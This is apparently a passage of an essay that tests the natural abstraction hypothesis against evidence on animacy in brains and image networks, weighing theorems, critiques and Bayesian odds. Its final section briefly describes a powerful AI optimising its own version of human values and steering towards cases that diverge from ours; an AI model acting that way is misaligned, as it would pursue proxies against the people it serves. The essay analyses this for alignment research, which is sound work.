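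Real cases meet the conditions only approximately. Redundancy approximately holds when little uncertainty about Λ, measured in bits, remains after seeing one part. A weaker version requires only that we can still work out Λ when any one part is missing.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any latent that meets the mediation condition determines any latent that meets the redundancy condition. If *X*₁ and *X*₂ each reveal some fact, they share that information, and the mediator has to contain everything they share. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent that mediates between those parts. If Alice's latent is natural, she can be sure that Bob's determines it, whatever concepts Bob uses. Only a natural latent gives her this guarantee, because Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, so Alice's has to be recoverable from *X*₁ alone.

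The theorem gives premise 5 limited support because it derives agreement from natural latents, whereas premise 5 infers natural latents from agreement. Alice's guarantee also covers every learner that meets the conditions, and a few hundred similarly trained networks are a small, unrepresentative sample of such learners.

The theorem also doesn't distinguish a first division from any other. It concerns what information a learner has, and a network in which animacy accounts for 3% of the variance can have the same information as one in which it accounts for 75%. Chan, Lang and Jenner raised the related problem that information theory ignores how a learner encodes what it knows. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, even if nobody can decrypt it in practice. Wentworth accepted this criticism. Two learners could therefore share a natural latent in the mathematical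 sense without either being able to interpret the other's version.

### An animal and its parts

The parts can be features of a single thing, such as its paws, eyes, movement and breathing. A thing with a paw very likely also has eyes, moves and breathes, so "animal" comes close to meeting the redundancy condition as long as the parts are large enough. Size matters because a single atom could belong to a dog or a cat, and a patch of fur could belong to a coat.

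Mediation is the harder condition to meet. Suppose half of all animals are birds and half are mammals, and that all of the birds and none of the mammals have wings and feathers. An animal then has a ½ probability of having wings and the same probability of having feathers. If "animal" were a mediator, the probability of both would be ¼, but it is ½. Wings and feathers are still strongly correlated among animals, and we need the narrower category "bird" to explain the correlation, while "owl" would explain more still. Mediation therefore favours narrow categories, which fits the evidence that people's categories start in the middle of the hierarchy and not at "animal".

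The theorem still implies that every mediator determines whether something is an animal, because each part reveals this. A learner that knows only species has enough information to separate animals from everything else, but it may never group the species that way. The label-trained networks in the Levels tests may be in roughly this situation, since they kept narrow categories apart but did not arrange them as people do.

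One possible repair is to build abstractions in layers, as a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested for trees. Firs have one summary and acacias another, and "tree" summarises what those summaries have in common. "Animal" could work the same way for dogs, owls and trout. But owls and robins share many features that trout lack, so the kinds are not independent given what all animals have in common. Evolution produced a branching hierarchy, and "animal" is one of many levels in it.

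### "Inanimate" as the remainder

"Animal" and "inanimate" are two values of the same latent, but "animal" is much more informative. If we learn that a hidden thing is an animal, we can guess that it eats, has a mouth and came from parents of the same kind. If we learn that it is inanimate, we mostly know what it lacks. It could be a rock, a hammer or a cloud, so it could be hard or soft, heavy or light, natural or manufactured. These features are also still correlated among inanimate things. Things made of stone, for example, tend to be both hard and heavy, and knowing that they are inanimate doesn't explain why.

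A defender could say that inanimate things all stay where they are until something moves them and don't react when approached. That describes rocks and hammers well, but rivers and clouds less well. It also describes most trees, so it would be a reason to group plants with objects, but not to think that objects form a kind.

The tree from monkey neurons shows the same imbalance, with clear groups on the animate branch and almost none on the inanimate one. We would expect this if "animal" were an abstraction and "inanimate" were everything left over, but also if the monkeys had no use for objects like furniture.

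### Plants, robots, corpses and dolls

The properties that make "animal" informative come in bundles, and some things have one bundle without the others.

| | Animal anatomy (face, limbs) | Behaviour (moves by itself, reacts) | Living processes (growth, metabolism) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | yes | yes | yes |
| Oak | no | hardly | yes |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | no | yes | no |
| Dead dog | yes | no | no |
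| Doll | yes, on the surface | no | no |

Having an animal's body, being an agent, and being alive are each candidates for a natural abstraction. A dead dog's paw still predicts that the dog has eyes, but it no longer predicts that the dog will move. So whether the dead dog belongs with the living one depends on whether the parts we started with include movement.

Chan, Lang and Jenner give a simpler example of this dependence. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line. We can tell from either particle's position which side both are on, so that information is redundant. But if we describe the same pair by their midpoint and the distance between them, the redundancy can disappear. Wentworth replies that physics is local, which gives a strong reason to describe the world region by region instead of mixing regions together.

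Locality justifies treating a paw and an eye as separate parts, but it is less helpful for deciding how long to observe an animal. A dead dog is hard to tell from a sleeping one in a photograph, but easy to tell apart in an hour of video. Most of the networks that researchers have compared with visual cortex learned from still photographs, so the abstraction they could most readily learn was based on anatomy.

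The conditions allow for error, so rare exceptions do little harm. If 98% of the faces a learner sees belong to animals or people, seeing a face leaves only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about whether the thing is animate. If half of them belong to dolls and soft toys, it leaves a full bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. These percentages are invented, but they show how a face could be a good sign of animacy in a forest but useless in a nursery, where many faces belong to toys.

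### Other senses and other goals

A learner trained only on satellite images in which each pixel covers ten metres would probably learn to separate water from land, cloud from ground, forest from desert, and farmland from wilderness. Plants would be by far the most prominent living things. Even an elephant is smaller than one pixel, so animals would be detectable only through effects such as grazed grass and worn tracks. This learner would observe the same planet as the monkeys and people in the experiments, yet animacy would not be its first division and might not be a division at all.

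Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, bases a general objection on differences of this kind. He argues that learners form the same abstractions only when they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals. In one of his examples, two players see the same grid of 36 squares, each black or white, and both have to keep their programs short. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the centre black and the rim white. The first will probably develop the concepts of a top and a bottom half, and the second those of a centre and a rim. Harwood says that if the hypothesis applies only to learners alike in all four respects, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

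In a comment on Harwood's post, Wentworth accepts only part of this. He agrees that learners need mostly the same environment, but says they don't need the same goals or pressures, and that a failure to converge across different goals would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis. Learners with different senses should also converge, though they need to be more capable. People cannot see radio waves or ultraviolet light, for example, but developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. A sufficiently capable satellite learner might likewise infer that something is eating the grass.

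Wentworth adds the condition that a learner's goals must demand general abilities. A narrow learner may use only some of the natural abstractions. This makes the hypothesis hard to test with existing image networks. Labelling photographs is a narrow goal, so a network that fails to group animals together need not count against the hypothesis. By the same reasoning, successes by equally narrow learners shouldn't count for much in its favor. The condition also doesn't support the claim that animacy comes first, since an abstraction that a learner reaches late and by inference is not its first division.

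### Convergence without natural abstractions

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post from May 2026, accepts that learners converge but explains it by analogy with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved much the same shape from very different ancestors because all of them needed to swim fast and efficiently. The shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same seas without one and look nothing like sharks. According to the post, learners likewise converge on a concept when their data, pressures and tasks are similar and there are few good solutions, but may diverge when any of these conditions changes.

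Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Computation uses energy, so every learner benefits from compressing what it knows. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but its position, momentum and a few other quantities are enough for many purposes. According to the post, even aliens should therefore have arithmetic and a concept of objects. Other influences depend more on the learner, such as its size, its senses and whether its data came from people. Aliens that live at our scale would probably share categories such as agents, tools, containers and liquids. None of these categories corresponds to "inanimate". "Agent" is close to one meaning of animacy, although it would include some robots and exclude sponges.

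Some influences shared among brains, or among networks, are easy to identify. Monkeys and people both have to recognise their own kind and avoid predators, and most image networks learn from photographs that people selected. James Betker, who had spent almost a year training generative models at OpenAI, had the impression that nearly all models trained on the same dataset for long enough end up at the same point, whatever their design (quoted in Willison, 2024). That is probably too strong for image recognition, since the kind of training signal seems to have mattered a great deal in the Levels tests. But if it is even roughly right, agreement among networks that share a dataset mainly reflects the dataset.

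The post's main example of fragile agreement is an image classifier that recognises apples as people do, until a change that people barely notice makes it label them as a toaster. The post also describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. Fooling these networks took changes that made sense to people. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, for instance, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. So whether a network learned something like the human concept depended on its design as well as its training photographs. With animacy, an ordinary cow-shaped mug is enough to expose a difference between networks and people, without any attack.

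Several readers of the post doubted that the two hypotheses differ. One argued that practically every learner faces the relevant pressures, which are to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently. Another pointed out that wings evolved repeatedly because physics allows only certain ways to fly, so convergent evolution is evidence about the world.

This reply is good where the pressures are universal, but some of the pressures behind animacy are not. A monkey that mistakes a leopard for a rock may die, while for an image network the same mistake is one error among a million, no worse than mistaking a rock for a hammer. The large share of animals in photograph collections also reflects photographers' interests more than the structure of the world.

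Another exchange raises a problem for most of the evidence about animacy. One reader objected that whether things cluster depends on how we measure similarity, since colours that are close in one colour system can be far apart in another. A second reader replied that natural abstractions don't need clusters, and gave the example of dots drawn from two sources and then smoothly warped until no clusters remain. A statistical analysis could still recover the two sources, because a reversible warp preserves the information. The same kind of warp can change which pictures are closest together in a brain or a network, and so change the top split of the tree. If natural abstractions are about information, the top split is therefore the wrong thing to measure.

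### One abstraction or several useful ones

John Maxwell distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the *unique* version, there is one definitive abstraction, and people and machines will converge on it. In the *useful* version, the set of good abstractions is small enough that a machine is likely to find the ones people use.

The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that animacy has a single natural boundary. Visual cortex groups a cow-shaped mug with cows, while networks trained on standard labels group it with mugs. WordNet groups oaks with dogs rather than with hammers. Some languages have a word for animals that excludes people. Each of these boundaries is useful for something, and none is obviously the definitive one.

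The useful version is consistent with all of this, but it risks being consistent with any result. In his reply to Harwood, Wentworth says that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set, so learners may choose different ones but should not spread out along a continuum. That would rule some results out. The gradient in human VTC, from people through other mammals to insects, looks like a continuum, but it does not refute him, because it could result from a few discrete properties added together, such as having a human-like face and a human-like body. To test this version with animacy, someone would have to list the boundaries it permits before looking at the data.

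### How far agreement moves the odds

In August 2024, Bogdan Ionut Cirstea wrote on LessWrong that Chen and Bonner's study of universal visual dimensions was "among the strongest evidence yet" for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The study is strong evidence that trained image networks share some dimensions. How much it supports the hypothesis depends on how likely the same result would be if the hypothesis were false.

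Suppose we start with even odds between two explanations, that animacy is a natural abstraction and that shared data and pressures produce the agreement. Suppose also that agreement has a probability of 0.9 under the first explanation and 0.7 under the second. These numbers are purely illustrative. Bayes' rule then gives

*P*(natural abstraction, given agreement) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.56.

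So the observation raises our credence only from 50% to 56%, because both explanations predict agreement. Further networks trained on similar photographs would raise it even less.

A better test would be a learner with different senses and goals, such as a robot that navigates a forest by sound and radar, surrounded by animals but never shown a photograph. The second pair of rows gives invented probabilities for that case.

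| Result | Probability if animacy is a natural abstraction | Probability if shared data and pressures explain agreement | Chance of natural abstraction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar networks agree | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |
| Similar networks disagree | 0.1 | 0.3 | 25% |
| A very different learner agrees | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| A very different learner disagrees | 0.4 | 0.8 | 33% |

The calculation favors premise 5 by assuming clear agreement. The label-trained networks do not seem to divide ordinary photographs mainly by animacy, and such a mixed result may be about equally likely under both explanations, which would leave the odds unchanged. The calculation also treats the explanations as mutually exclusive, but both could be partly right, since *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* itself counts natural latents as one source of convergence.

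### Why alignment researchers care

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that people care about things like trees, cars and other people, and not directly about the particles they are made of. To specify what we want, we need a way to refer to such things inside a machine that may describe the world quite differently. If the hypothesis is true, capable machines will already have roughly the concepts we need. *Convergence of abstractions* suggests that if a system's model of the world represents human values accurately enough, researchers could build a simpler optimiser around the model and point it at that representation. The page says this is far from a sufficient plan for safety.

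In *Dialogue*, an online discussion of whether "good" is a natural abstraction, the researcher known as davidad argues that leading models learned such an abstraction somewhere between the capability levels of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and no longer merely mirror human values. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* warns that a model's concept of goodness could match ours in a very large number of cases and still diverge from it under strong optimisation, as in the apple and toaster examples. A reader who defended natural abstractions in reply to that post also guessed that "good", as people understand it, is not one.

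Animacy is poor evidence for either side. It is among the coarsest distinctions in vision, and you can usually tell from a single photograph whether something is animate, whereas whether an action is fair, or whether a person would consent to it, often depends on facts that no photograph shows. Animacy, as a yes-or-no division, also gives at most one bit of information about each thing. A description of what people value would have to be far more detailed, so two learners could differ in many more ways without anyone noticing.

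A mismatch over human values could also do more harm than one over animacy. Visual cortex and image networks treat cow-shaped mugs differently, but this is harmless because such mugs are rare and nobody designs them to exploit the difference. A powerful system that optimised for its own version of human values would tend to steer towards cases where that version differs from ours, because some of those cases would score highest.
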